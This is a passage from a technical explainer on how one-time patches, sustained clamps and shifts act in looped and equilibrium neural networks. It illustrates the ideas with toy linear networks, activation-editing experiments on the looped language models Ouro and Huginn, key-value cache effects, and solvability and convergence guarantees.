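In the table, the shift's excess over 9 is the running total of the patch's excesses: 5, then 5 + 4, then 5 + 4 + 2. A shift adds 5 again at every repetition, and the effect of each addition fades as a patch's does. These effects add up exactly because this network is linear. In a nonlinear network, they would add up only approximately, and only for small shifts.

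A clamp, by contrast, adds an amount that varies. At first it adds 5 to what the layer computes for unit 1. Once unit 2 has reached 8, the layer computes 7 for unit 1, and the clamp adds only 3. Mooij and colleagues give a physical example, in which someone keeps a wolf population at a target size by killing surplus wolves and bringing in new ones when there are too few.

A shift of 3 therefore gives the same resting state as a clamp at 10. The same reasoning applies to nonlinear networks. If a shift brings unit i to rest at a value v, the other units satisfy the equations they would satisfy under do(z_i = v), so the two resting states match whenever those equations have only one solution. The two interventions have different effects when the input changes. With x1 = 6, the unedited network rests at (10, 8), so clamping unit 1 at 10 has no effect, but a shift of 3 still raises y by 9.

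Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, treat clamps and shifts as cases of a shift-scale intervention, which replaces f_i with a·f_i + b. Setting a = 0 gives a clamp at b, a = 1 gives a shift by b, and a = 0.5 with b = 0 halves the layer's output for that unit. They prove that applying two shift-scale interventions in sequence is equivalent to applying a single one. The order matters, since halving and then adding 5 gives 0.5f + 5, while adding 5 and then halving gives 0.5f + 2.5. No choice of a and b produces a one-time patch, because shift-scale interventions change only equations.

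### Clamping a direction

In a language model, a concept often corresponds to a pattern across many units, or a direction in the space of possible states. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is the state, the dot product h·d measures how much of the concept the state contains. Subtracting (h·d)d removes the concept, adding (c − h·d)d sets its amount to c, and adding αd increases it by α. Any of these operations is a patch if it is done once. If they are done at every repetition, the first two are clamps and the third is a shift.

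Clamping a direction can interfere with every unit's equation at once. Suppose a researcher holds the sum of units 1 and 2 at 20. If the direction weights both units equally, the formula adds the same amount to each. The network settles at (10, 10), where the layer alone would produce (8, 8) and the clamp adds 2 to each unit. Neither unit satisfies its own equation any more, and only the constraint on the difference between them still holds.

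The researcher could also hold the sum at 20 by adjusting unit 1 alone. Unit 2 would then obey its equation, and the network's equilibrium would be about (11.1, 8.9). The instruction "hold the sum at 20" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which equations the intervention may override, just as clamping a unit requires knowing which equation belongs to that unit. Adding a multiple of d, as the formula above does, is a convention for choosing how to intervene.

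### Comparing two runs on the same input

A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. Saha and colleagues formalise counterfactuals with a twin model, which has two copies of the equations that share all their external inputs. The researcher intervenes on one copy and compares it with the other. In a neural network the researcher knows the input and can run both copies, whereas in a study of patients many of the external inputs are unobserved and have to be inferred.

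The two runs must share every external input, which may include more than the text. Huginn starts its loop from a random state, so that state is an external input too. The starting state no longer matters if the model has converged to a single fixed point, but it might matter after a limited number of passes. Wang and Reid (2026) therefore fixed the random seed for each run in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*.

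Activation patching copies activations from a source run into a target run on a different input. In the two-unit network, the source run has x1 = 6, a resting state of (10, 8) and an output of 18, and the target run has x1 = 3 and an output of 9. The input x1 affects the network only through unit 1, so transferring unit 1's value from the source should transfer the whole output. Clamping unit 1 at its source value of 10 does this, raising y to 18. Patching in the same value only once leaves y at 9. Adding the difference in unit 1's value between the two runs, 5, as a shift overshoots to 24, because that difference already includes the loop's amplification and the loop amplifies it again.

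### Single-loop and sustained edits in Ouro

Wang and Reid tested whether a single edit and a sustained edit have different effects in trained language models. They compared two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn, with Qwen3.6-27B, a standard transformer with 64 separate layers. Ouro-2.6B runs a block of 48 layers four times. Huginn has a much shorter loop that receives the encoded input again on every pass, and it ran for 16 passes.

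The directions for concepts came from the Jacobian lens, a method that averages the derivatives of a later state with respect to an earlier one, here over 1,000 passages of text. The resulting matrix shows how a small change to the earlier state affects the later one on average. Working backwards through the matrix from a word's output weights gives the direction in the earlier state that favours that word.

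In the main experiment, the answer to each prompt depended on an intermediate concept, such as a country. Wang and Reid replaced the hidden state's component along that concept's direction with a component along another concept's direction, at every token in a band of middle layers. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the answer that the new concept implied. In Qwen, the edit succeeded in 42% of 192 trials. In Ouro, it succeeded in 38% when applied to loops 2, 3 and 4 together, and in 21%, 29% and 25% when applied to loop 2, 3 or 4 alone, respectively. Ouro answered only 42 of 64 prompts correctly without any edit, which limits how often the edit could succeed.

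Editing one loop is a one-time patch spread over several of its layers, while editing all three is a clamp that begins at loop 2. To see why the patches did worse, Wang and Reid checked where the original and new answers ranked among the model's predictions at the end of each loop. In unedited runs, the original answer typically ranked first by the end of loop 2. When an edit to loop 2 alone failed, the new answer had reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop but fell to 44 by loop 4, as later loops rebuilt the original answer and returned it to first place. When the three-loop edit succeeded, it drove the original answer down to a median rank of 294.

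Rebuilding cannot explain why editing loop 4 alone usually failed, because loop 4 is the last loop. Wang and Reid propose instead that those edits failed because settled content is hard to displace. The original answer was already in first place when loop 4 began, and in failed trials the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. Something roughly similar happens in the two-unit network at repetition 0 of the clamp, when unit 1 is already at 10 but unit 2 still has its earlier settled value, so y is 14 instead of 18.

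Wang and Reid describe the loop 3 result as falling between the other two, but at 29% it is higher than both. The two explanations are still consistent with it, because there is less rebuilding after an edit to loop 3 than after one to loop 2, and the answer is less settled at loop 3 than at loop 4. But the 95% confidence intervals for the three single-loop edits overlap, so their order is weak evidence.

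The breakdown by type of concept complicates the overall result:

| Loops edited in Ouro | All trials (of 192) | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) | Numbers (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 only | 40 | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 only | 48 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

For countries, editing one loop worked almost as well as sustaining the edit, so nearly all of the sustained edit's advantage came from months and animals. Wang and Reid suggest that countries are easier because their directions are well separated, with an average cosine of 0.36 (1 means the directions coincide). Animals have almost the same average, 0.39, but behaved very differently, so separation cannot be the whole explanation.

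### How the original answer comes back

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) classifies Ouro as a carry loop, in which the prompt enters once and afterwards exists only in the state. The information used to rebuild the answer after the edit must therefore survive in the state, in directions that the edit did not touch.

Wang and Reid's ablation experiments support the same conclusion. They took 42 prompts that Ouro had answered correctly and 28 that Huginn had, and removed either the direction of one concept in the prompt or the ten concept directions that best reconstructed the state at each layer and token. The table shows how many answers stayed correct. "Early" means loop 2 in Ouro and the second of the three edited stretches of passes in Huginn.

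| What they removed | Where | Ouro (of 42) | Huginn (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | All edited passes | 30 | 17 |
| One direction | Early only | 42 | 28 |
| One direction | Last only | 32 | 17 |
| Ten directions | All edited passes | 0 | 1 |
| Ten directions | Early only | 6 | 27 |
| Ten directions | Last only | 0 | 0 |
| Ten random word directions | All edited passes | 37 | 26 |

Removing one direction from Ouro's loop 2 changed no answers, but removing ten left only 6 of 42 correct. Later loops could apparently restore one missing concept from what remained, but usually not ten. However, the comparison also changes which concepts are removed, since the ten are whichever were most prominent in the state and might include the answer itself.

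Wang and Reid attribute the rebuilding to Ouro's training, which required the state at the end of every loop to predict the next word. They argue that each loop converts its results into a form close to words, and the next loop converts them back. For one riddle about a boot-shaped country, both loop 2 and loop 3 represented Italy, although the prompt never named it. When Wang and Reid used the lens to carry loop 2's state across the boundary, only about a tenth of the expected Italy component arrived, so loop 3 seems to have computed the country again.

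These results are weaker evidence about equilibrium models than the contrast between 38% and 21% might suggest. Blayney and colleagues found that the smaller Ouro-1.4B does not reach a fixed point. Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser test, counting a token as settled when the last steps of its state were less than a quarter the size of the first ones. In Ouro-2.6B, 93–96% of tokens passed, compared with 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B. But shrinking steps do not establish a fixed point, and Ouro-2.6B predicted text best at its fourth pass and got worse over the next two. Its four-pass unrolled graph is therefore the safer causal model. The three-loop edit is a sustained intervention on that graph, so the 38% does not measure how an equilibrium moves.

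The study also tests only one pretrained checkpoint of each design. Ouro and Huginn differ in training, supervision and input injection, so comparing them cannot show which difference makes an edit last. Wang and Reid repeated the Ouro experiments on a version trained further on reasoning and got similar figures, 35% for the sustained edit and 17%, 28% and 26% for the single-loop edits. The result is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one set of weights, but the two models are not independent, because the second was trained from the first.

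### Changing the input that Huginn re-reads

Huginn comes much closer to the equilibrium case than Ouro does, as the table shows. Removing ten directions early left 27 of 28 answers correct in Huginn, but made most of Ouro's correct answers wrong. Swapping a concept early also had little effect in Huginn. Swapping it only in the second-to-last stretch succeeded 3% of the time, and swapping it only in the last stretch gave exactly the same results as swapping it in all three, with a 13% success rate. These rates are low partly because Huginn answered only 44% of the prompts correctly before any edit.

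This is how one-time patches behave when they fade. Wang and Reid also offer a different explanation for the swaps. A lens direction is accurate only within about two passes of the point for which they fitted it, so an early edit could fail because it changed the wrong direction. This explanation is less plausible for the ten-direction ablation, because removing random directions from all three stretches of the same model did much less damage. However, Wang and Reid did not run an edit through every pass, which would distinguish fading from an edit to the wrong direction.

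Their experiments on the input avoid the problem because they do not depend on lens directions. Wang and Reid took three pairs of equally long prompts that differed in one word. From partway through a run onward, they replaced the encoded input that Huginn receives at each pass with that of the other prompt in the pair. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, including those with the swap at pass 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one came close to first place within about four.

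The equilibrium equations predict this pattern. Replacing x changes the equations, so the state should move to the new fixed point however long it spent near the old one. In the two-unit network, changing x1 from 3 to 6 at any repetition eventually moves y from 9 to 18.

Weakening the input had an equally large effect. When Wang and Reid scaled it to a quarter of its strength or less, the predicted next word changed for all eight prompts, even when they did this only for the last four passes. When they removed the input entirely from pass 8, the answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. They conclude that Huginn keeps recomputing its content from the input and that its state alone can hold it for only about two passes.

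Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar contrast when they added random noise once, at the start of the loop. Noise with four times the magnitude of the starting state made every carry loop they tested produce broken or unrelated text. Noise of fifty times that magnitude had little effect on models that re-read their input, including Huginn. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a carry loop's starting state is its only copy of the encoded prompt, while a re-reading loop starts from random numbers anyway.

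A patch does not always fade in a model that re-reads its input. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied one small looped transformer that re-reads its input but uses successive passes to advance a multi-step computation. When they swapped its state once, the next step followed the swapped state.

### Caches and memory cells belong to the state

A patch can also fail because it changes only part of the state. The state includes everything that one repetition passes to the next, which in many models is more than the hidden values. Huang and colleagues define the state of a looped language model as the pair of all tokens' hidden values and the key-value cache. A fixed point is then a pair that another pass leaves unchanged.

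If a researcher clamps a unit of an earlier token during text generation, after the model has filled the cache, later tokens still use the old cache entries. The clamp affects later tokens only if the model recomputes the cache with the clamp in place.

The clearest demonstration comes from a model that does not settle. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, trained small looped transformers on Rule 30, which updates each cell in a row of black or white cells according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. The rows had 64 cells, and each pass had to produce the next row. One comparison model, CoTFormer, lets every pass attend to keys and values stored by earlier passes. It began to make errors soon after it ran past its trained depth.

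Kavuncu and Hafez then intervened once, around the point of failure. They replaced the hidden values with a clean encoding of the correct row, cleared the cache, did both, or did neither. The table shows the average gain in cell accuracy, in percentage points, over the next five passes. Guessing gets 50% of cells right, so a gain of about 50 points is a complete repair.

| Earlier passes that CoTFormer's cache keeps | Correct the hidden values | Clear the cache | Do both |
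|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 0.1 | 49.8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 49.9 |
| 8 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 49.2 |
| All | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.7 |

With the full cache, patching the hidden values or the cache alone had no effect, but patching both repaired the computation. A researcher who tried only the separate patches could have concluded that neither mattered. The evidence for the full cache comes from two trained models and six interventions, and every repair had failed by pass 40.

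Kavuncu and Hafez propose LSTM-UT, a model that carries a separate memory cell instead of a growing cache. They trained versions of it to recall earlier rows, then swapped the memory cells of two runs just before recall. For some rows, the output followed the other run. In one trained model, it exactly matched the other run's row from two steps back for 99.6% of test inputs. For other rows, the swap changed almost nothing because the model kept them in its hidden values. Models trained in the same way differed in which rows they kept in the cell and which in the hidden values, so a researcher cannot tell from the architecture where a memory is stored.

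A disturbance can also persist in one part of the state after it has faded from another. When Kavuncu and Hafez slightly rotated the hidden values of LSTM-UT at one pass, the difference from an undisturbed run soon shrank in both the hidden values and the cell. In a version without the forget gate, which lets the cell discard old content, the hidden values recovered about as quickly, but the difference in the cell kept growing.

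Kavuncu and Hafez's results also show that a disturbance can fade without a fixed point. In the plain looped transformer, a small disturbance to the hidden values took 39 passes to halve. Multiplying the carried-over state by 0.9 on each pass, with nothing else changed, cut this to 6 passes. The state kept moving from row to row in both cases, but with the scaling, the disturbed run soon rejoined the undisturbed one.

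### When a patch changes nothing

Researchers usually take a null result from activation patching as evidence against the patched component. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, follows this reading: if the output does not change, the relevant information was "encoded elsewhere". Someone who applies this to a loop would conclude that a unit is irrelevant if patching it once does not change the output.

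In a feedforward network, the inference is reasonable, if imperfect, because the network never recomputes the patched value. The inference fails completely in a network with a single fixed point that it always reaches, because every one-time patch gives a null result if the network has time to settle, whatever the unit does. For example, unit 1 of the two-unit network transmits the whole effect of x1, but patching it once still leaves y at 9.

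Measuring soon after the patch shows that the unit has an effect, since y is 14 right after the patch and 11 two repetitions later. This is the right approach for a model that stops after a few passes. In an equilibrium model, though, the size of the effect depends on when the researcher measures it, and none of these values is the network's answer. A null result after settling shows only that the network recovers from the disturbance. Ouro lost no answers when one direction was removed from loop 2, but lost 12 of 42 when it was removed from all three edited loops. The concept mattered, but the later loops could make up for its absence from loop 2.

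A clamp is a better test of relevance, but it can miss an effect too. If two units carry the same information, the network may still work when only one is clamped. Similarly, CoTFormer kept giving wrong answers until Kavuncu and Hafez had changed both parts of its state. A clamp can also push the state outside the range in which the network works. When Wang and Reid doubled the strength of their three-loop edit, successes in Ouro fell from 73 to 14 of 192. Swapping one number for another never changed an answer as intended in either Ouro or Huginn. In Ouro, the directions for different numbers had an average cosine of 0.64. This overlap might explain the failures there, but the directions for months overlapped slightly more, and the sustained edit still worked in 16 of 48 cases. It remains unclear whether the models don't use the number directions or the edits were the wrong ones.

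## When an intervened network still has one reachable equilibrium

Clamping a unit changes a network's equations. Even in a trained network, the new equations may have no solution, several solutions, or a single solution that the solver never reaches. These problems did not appear in the two-unit network because clamping z2 at 2 left exactly one equilibrium, but they do occur in other networks just as small.

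### Solvability, group by group

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, worked out the general theory of causal models with loops. The equations in such a model can have many solutions or none. For example, any pair of equal numbers solves z1 = z2 and z2 = z1, but no pair does if the first equation becomes z1 = z2 + 1. Bongers and colleagues call a model solvable if its equations have a solution for practically every setting of the external inputs, and uniquely solvable if they have exactly one.

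Clamping units disables their equations and keeps the rest, so unique solvability has to hold for parts of a model too. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a group of units if that group's equations have exactly one solution whatever values the other units take. If the model is uniquely solvable with respect to the units a clamp leaves free, the clamped network has exactly one equilibrium.

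A model that passes this test for every possible group of units is a simple SCM, and all acyclic models are simple. Bongers and colleagues prove that clamping any units of a simple model leaves it simple. The twin model used for counterfactuals is also simple, so every comparison between an edited and an unedited run has one answer. The same property lets a researcher replace a group of units with a single box, which matters for circuits.

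Outside this class, familiar causal reasoning fails. In one example, x2 depends on the sum of x3 and x4. Normally x3 cancels x4, and the equations have a solution. Clamping x3 removes the cancellation and leaves x2 and x4 each equal to the other plus a different term, so there is no solution. Clamping x4 as well restores a solution.

In another example, clamping x1 changes x4 even though no chain of arrows leads from x1 to x4, so a search for a circuit between them would find nothing. The equation for x3 is x3 = x3, which any number satisfies, and x4 copies x3. The equation for x2 has a solution only when x3 equals x1, so x3, and therefore x4, must match the clamped value of x1.

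When the equations are linear, a group of units has exactly one solution if the submatrix of I − J for that group has a nonzero determinant. Here I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's derivatives with respect to its own state. The two-unit network has three groups, with determinants 1, 1 and 0.6, so it is simple. The number of groups roughly doubles with each added unit, so checking them all is infeasible in a large network. A researcher who plans a single clamp only has to check the group it leaves free.

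### A clamp that removes a brake

Being simple says nothing about whether a solver reaches the solution. Consider this network, with x = 3:

z1 = 1.5 z1 − z2 + x
z2 = 0.8 z1

The network's resting state is (10, 8). Unit 1 amplifies itself, and unit 2 dampens it. Together they settle because the spectral radius of J is 0.89, which means disturbances shrink by about a tenth per iteration in the long run. The three determinants are −0.5, 1 and 0.3. Since none is zero, the model is simple and has exactly one solution under every clamp.

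If a researcher clamps z2 at 7, unit 1's equation becomes z1 = 1.5 z1 − 4, and its only solution is 8. Repeating the layer from z1 = 10 gives 11, 12.5, 14.75 and 18.125, and the values keep rising because each repetition multiplies the distance from 8 by 1.5. Broyden's method also goes from 10 to 11, but then uses the residuals at those two points to reach 8 in the next step. Damping made the iteration converge in the earlier example f(z) = 3 − 2z, but it cannot do so here, because with damping α each step still multiplies the distance from 8 by 1 + 0.5α.

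The two answers even differ in the direction of the effect. Unit 2 inhibits unit 1, so lowering unit 2 should raise unit 1, and under repetition it does. With the root-finder, unit 1 instead falls from 10 to 8. Neither computation contains a mistake. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) note in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* that unstable fixed points are allowed when a network is defined by its equation, but not when it is defined as the limit of endless repetition. An equilibrium model that runs Broyden's method would output the result for 8, while a looped transformer with the same weights would diverge. Mooij and colleagues' theorem about clamps does not cover this case because it requires the clamped system to settle. Any claim about the effect of this clamp therefore has to specify the solver.

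A common control experiment, clamping a unit at the value it already has, should change nothing, but it fails here too. Clamping z2 at its existing value of 8 leaves z1 = 10 as a solution but makes it unstable, so a rounding error in unit 1 grows by half on every repetition.

Training does not necessarily rule out such networks. In *Gradient flow for deep equilibrium single-index models*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) analysed a linear model whose output y satisfies y = v·x + wy, where v and w are learned. The equation has a solution for any w except 1, but applying it repeatedly reaches that solution only if w lies between −1 and 1. They proved that idealised training, with infinitely small steps, never arrives at w = 1 unless it starts there, and that it converges to a perfect fit given sufficiently varied data. If w starts above 1, it therefore stays above 1, and with such data the model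 learns to give the right answer to every input at a fixed point that repetition does not reach.

### A unit that returns to its old value

Changing one coefficient from 1.5 to 1 creates a different problem:

z1 = z1 − z2 + x
z2 = 0.8 z1

With x = 3, the network settles at (3.75, 3), at the same long-run rate as before. Each repetition adds x − z2 to unit 1, so unit 1 stops changing only when z2 equals x. If a researcher clamps z2 at 2, unit 1 rises by 1 on every repetition, and no solver can find an equilibrium because the equations have no solution. If the researcher clamps z2 at 3 instead, every value of unit 1 is a solution. Bongers and colleagues describe such a unit as having a self-cycle, meaning that its equation does not determine its value even when everything else is known. In a linear model, this happens when the unit's coefficient on itself is exactly 1.

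Adding 0.4 to unit 2's equation leaves the network with a solution, but oddly, unit 2 ends where it started. It rises to 3.4, drops to 2.76 by the fourth iteration, and eventually returns to 3. Unit 1 falls from 3.75 to 3.25, so the output z1 + z2 falls from 6.75 to 6.25. Anyone who watched only unit 2 would conclude that the shift had failed. In the response matrix, which collects the effects of shifts, unit 2's diagonal entry is zero. Adding 0.4 to unit 1's equation instead moves unit 2 to 3.4.

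Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study this behaviour under the name perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds at first to a lasting change, then returns to its original value as the system comes to rest. In one of their examples, a model of viral infection, raising the production of the cells that the virus attacks does not change the final number of infected cells. They also show that, in such systems, methods for inferring causal arrows from data collected at equilibrium can point them the wrong way.

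The clearest example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The water level stops changing only when outflow equals inflow. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first, but as the water level falls, the pressure drops and the outflow returns to the rate of the tap. The water level corresponds to unit 1 and the outflow to unit 2. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, analyzed the tub's equations and found that changing the outflow's own equation affects the equilibrium pressure and water level but not the equilibrium outflow.

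Blom and colleagues also describe a way to hold the outflow at a chosen rate, in which a hose adds or removes water until the level produces that outflow. This overrides the equation that balances inflow against outflow but keeps the drain's equation. They therefore specify a clamp by both the variable it holds and the equation it overrides. In the two-unit network, the usual pairing of unit 2 with equation 2 fails, because forcing z2 to 2 directly gives no resting state. Adjusting unit 1 until z2 equals 2 gives a resting state of (2.5, 2).

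A trained network will rarely have a coefficient of exactly 1, but a coefficient close to 1 has nearly the same effect. If unit 1 keeps 99% of its old value, the network's equilibrium is about (3.7, 2.96). Clamping z2 at 2 now has a solution, but it puts unit 1 at 100, where a network trained on values near 4 may behave unpredictably. Looped networks with plain residual connections are particularly prone to this problem because they carry over the whole old state.

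### Guarantees that survive a clamp

A stronger condition is that the layer is a contraction, meaning there is a number κ below 1 such that, for any two states, the layer's outputs are at most κ times as far apart as the states were. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the layer has exactly one fixed point and that applying the layer repeatedly converges to it from any starting state.

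The guarantee still holds when some units are clamped. If two states agree on the clamped units, all the distance between them comes from the free units. The layer's outputs for these states are at most κ times as far apart, and leaving the clamped coordinates out of a Euclidean distance never increases it. The update on the free units is therefore also a contraction, with the same κ. Saha and colleagues prove this for Euclidean distance and a wider family of distances, and conclude that every contraction is a simple SCM.

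With Euclidean distance, the argument also covers clamping the state's component along a direction d. The clamp replaces the layer's output with its projection orthogonal to d, plus a constant. This projection does not increase distances either, so the clamped network is still a contraction.

A spectral radius below 1 gives no such protection. Both awkward networks above have a spectral radius of 0.89, but clamping unit 2 deletes its row and column from J, leaving 1.5 in one network and 1 in the other. Any linear layer with a spectral radius below 1 is a contraction under some measure of distance, but if that measure mixes the units together, leaving one out can increase a distance. In ordinary distance, one repetition of the first network can stretch a disturbance by a factor of 1.93, while the original two-unit network multiplies it by at most 0.8. Deleting units can raise the spectral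 radius only if J contains negative entries, so in a linear network without inhibition, a spectral radius below 1 is enough to guarantee one reachable equilibrium after clamping.

Looped transformers may well fail the contraction test. Buehlmaier measured the spectral radius and the largest possible one-step stretch at the fixed points of small, randomly initialised models. When every unit kept 30% of its old value, the spectral radius averaged 0.84 and the stretch averaged 1.88. The stretch exceeded 1 at every fixed point found in models where all units kept the same share of their old values.

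Buehlmaier proves that these models always have at least one fixed point, because normalisation bounds what the layer can add and each unit keeps less than all of its old value. A short extension of the proof covers networks with clamped units, since the same bound applies to the free units. But repeatedly applying the layer may not lead to a fixed point. Among models whose units kept 90% of their old value, between 17% and 20% of random initialisations had not settled after 20,000 repetitions at most of the widths tested, and 29% had not settled at the largest width. Their states stayed bounded but kept changing.

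If such a model comes to rest after a clamp, a researcher can check that clamp by computing J at the new state, deleting the clamped units' rows and columns, and seeing whether the spectral radius of the remaining matrix is below 1. Buehlmaier shows that this calculation can proceed one token at a time in models whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens. Passing the check means that small disturbances die out, but the network may still have another resting state.

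### How far a unit can be scaled

In a shift-scale intervention, a·f_i + b, only the factor a affects contraction, because the shift b moves both of the states being compared by the same amount. The proof by Saha and colleagues covers any combination of factors between −1 and 1 across units, including in the twin model. For factors outside this range, they require κ times the largest absolute factor to be below 1.

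In the two-unit network, κ is 0.8, so the guarantee holds for factors below 1.25. The true limit is higher:

| Factor on unit 1 | Signal left after one trip round the loop | Solution for z1 | What repetition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 | Reaches 5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 30 | Reaches 30 |
| 2.5 | 1 | None | Grows steadily |
| 3 | 1.2 | −45 | Runs away upwards |

Doubling unit 1 is harmless, although the condition does not cover this case. Tripling it causes the same disagreement as the missing brake: a root-finder returns a large negative value, while the loop's values increase. Researchers often amplify a feature to see what it does, but in a loop the solution can change sign between one amplification strength and the next.

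Saha and colleagues' approach requires the contraction to hold over the whole state space, and they expect many realistic feedback systems to violate this condition somewhere while still having a unique equilibrium. The condition is also hard to certify for a large model that one can only run. It is most useful to engineers who can build it into the architecture.

### Monotone networks

Contraction excludes strong negative feedback, which is often harmless. In 2020, Winston and Kolter introduced a less restrictive design, the monotone equilibrium network, which Anil and colleagues cite as guaranteeing convergence to a unique fixed point. Its layer has the form z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where W, U and b are learned and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The design restricts W so that, for some positive m and every vector v, the product v·Wv is at most (1 − m)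 times the squared length of v. Roughly, this prevents any pattern of activity from reinforcing itself at full strength or more, but does not limit how strongly it can suppress itself.

The original guarantee concerns the unedited network, but it extends to networks with clamped units. The clamped units send constant signals to the free units, and these signals act like part of the input. The connections among the free units are a block of W. Any vector over the free units can be extended to all units by setting the other entries to zero, and the restriction on W applies to the extended vector. The block therefore satisfies the restriction with the same m, so the free units form a smaller monotone network with its own unique solution.

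Under the restriction, there cannot be two different solutions if σ acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. Let v be the difference between any two solutions, so that Wv is the difference between the signals that enter σ. Each unit's entry in v then has the same sign as its entry in Wv and is no larger in size. Multiplying the two entries and adding over all units shows that v·Wv is at least the squared length of v. But under the restriction, v·Wv is smaller than that unless v is zero, so the two solutions must be the same. This argument does not carry over to layers that normalise across units, because σ then no longer acts on each unit separately.

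Both awkward networks violate the restriction, because a vector with activity only in unit 1 gives a product of 1.5 or 1 times its squared length. The restriction does allow strong inhibition. For example, a single unit with z = max(0, −3z + x) and x = 3 has one solution, 0.75. Repeating the update from zero alternates between 3 and 0 forever, but damping with α = 0.25 reaches 0.75 at the first step. Monotone networks keep a unique solution under every clamp, and a suitable solver will reach it.

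### When there are several equilibria

Most equilibrium models in use have neither guarantee. A single unit can show what then becomes possible:

z = tanh(2z + x)

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the factor of 2 lets the unit reinforce itself. The equation has these solutions:

| x | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | −0.585 | 0.986 |
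| 0.6 | None | None | 0.989 |

The lower and upper solutions attract nearby states, and the middle one repels them. At x = 0.5, a run that starts below the middle solution, −0.585, ends at −0.802, and a run that starts above it ends at 0.986. As x increases, the lower and middle solutions approach each other and merge at a point called a fold, where the slope of the layer equals 1. Setting the slope, 2(1 − z²), to 1 gives z = −0.707 at the fold, and substituting this into the equation gives x = 0.533. For larger x, only the upper solution remains.

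Suppose the unit rests at −0.802 with x = 0.5. Raising x to 0.6 moves it to 0.989. Lowering x back to 0.5 does not return it to −0.802, because 0.986 is also a solution at x = 0.5 and the state is already close to it. If the network starts from its last state each time, its output depends on the order of its inputs.

A one-time patch can now have a permanent effect. Overwriting −0.802 with −0.5 moves the unit to 0.986, where it stays, although no equation has changed. Overwriting it with −0.6 has no lasting effect, because −0.6 is below the dividing point.

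A clamp can also create several equilibria in a network that had one. Applying tanh to unit 1 in the network with the brake, with x = 0, gives z1 = tanh(1.5 z1 − z2) and z2 = 0.8 z1. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), and small disturbances there die out. Clamping z2 at 0, its equilibrium value, leaves z1 = tanh(1.5 z1), which has solutions at −0.859, 0 and 0.859. The solution at 0 is now unstable, so any small disturbance sends unit 1 to one of the other two. Because tanh is bounded, unit 1 settles at a finite value instead of running away, and the output looks like an ordinary result.

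### Path independence in trained networks

Anil and colleagues asked how often trained equilibrium models depend on where they start. They call a model path independent on an input if it ends in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. To measure this, they run the solver from its usual start, often zero, then run it again on the same input from the resting state of a different input, and compute the cosine between the two results. The average over many inputs is the asymptotic alignment score, which is 1 when the two results point in the same direction for every input.

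They also searched for starting states that would lead the network elsewhere. The two tasks were tracing the path through a maze and determining, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The test problems were larger than those in training.

| Task | Alignment score | Accuracy | Accuracy from the worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
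| Maze | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Bit string | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| Bit string | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

The first maze network's accuracy depends on its starting state: it is 87% when the network starts from zero, but other starting states reduce it to 0%. For the networks with high scores, the search found no starting state that lowered accuracy.

Across many training configurations, networks with higher path-independence scores were more accurate on harder problems. To test whether the relation was causal, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of repetitions, made the networks more path independent and more accurate. Penalising agreement between runs from different starts lowered both. For individual inputs, answers were more likely to be correct when runs from different starts agreed, so the test can flag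 doubtful answers even when the correct ones are unknown.

Path independence does not require a fixed point. One maze network scored 0.99 for path independence but never settled. It entered one cycle of states when its layer was applied repeatedly and a different cycle under Broyden's method, and both gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. For such a network, the output may be well defined even though the resting value of a particular unit is not. The score compares only the directions of states, so two states of very different length can count as identical.

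Later work supports a weaker claim for looped transformers. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, in the stable regime it identifies, small changes to the starting state do not alter the fixed point, which still depends on the input. The tanh unit at −0.802 has the same property, but a large enough change to its starting state still moves it to the other branch. The Sudoku results in *Equilibrium Reasoners* depended on restarts from random states, so at least some strong puzzle solvers are sensitive to their starting state.

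None of these tests involved clamped networks. A high score for the original equations is weak evidence about the altered ones, as the tanh version of the brake shows. Testing clamped networks takes little extra work, since the same procedure works with a clamp in place. A researcher can run the clamped network from zero, from its unedited resting state and from the resting states of other inputs, and compare the results.

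### What to report when starts disagree

One reply is to fix the starting state and the solver and treat both as part of the model. Anil and colleagues do this in their notation, where the function that returns a fixed point takes both the input and the starting guess as arguments. Every intervention under which the solver converges then has a single, reproducible answer. This approach is right for questions about what a deployed network would output, because that network also has a particular solver and starting state.

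Its weakness is that the result can depend on the starting state. With x = 0.5, the tanh unit settles at 0.986 if it starts from zero, but stays at −0.802 if it was already resting there. Edited and unedited runs therefore need to start from the same state, as in the Huginn experiments.

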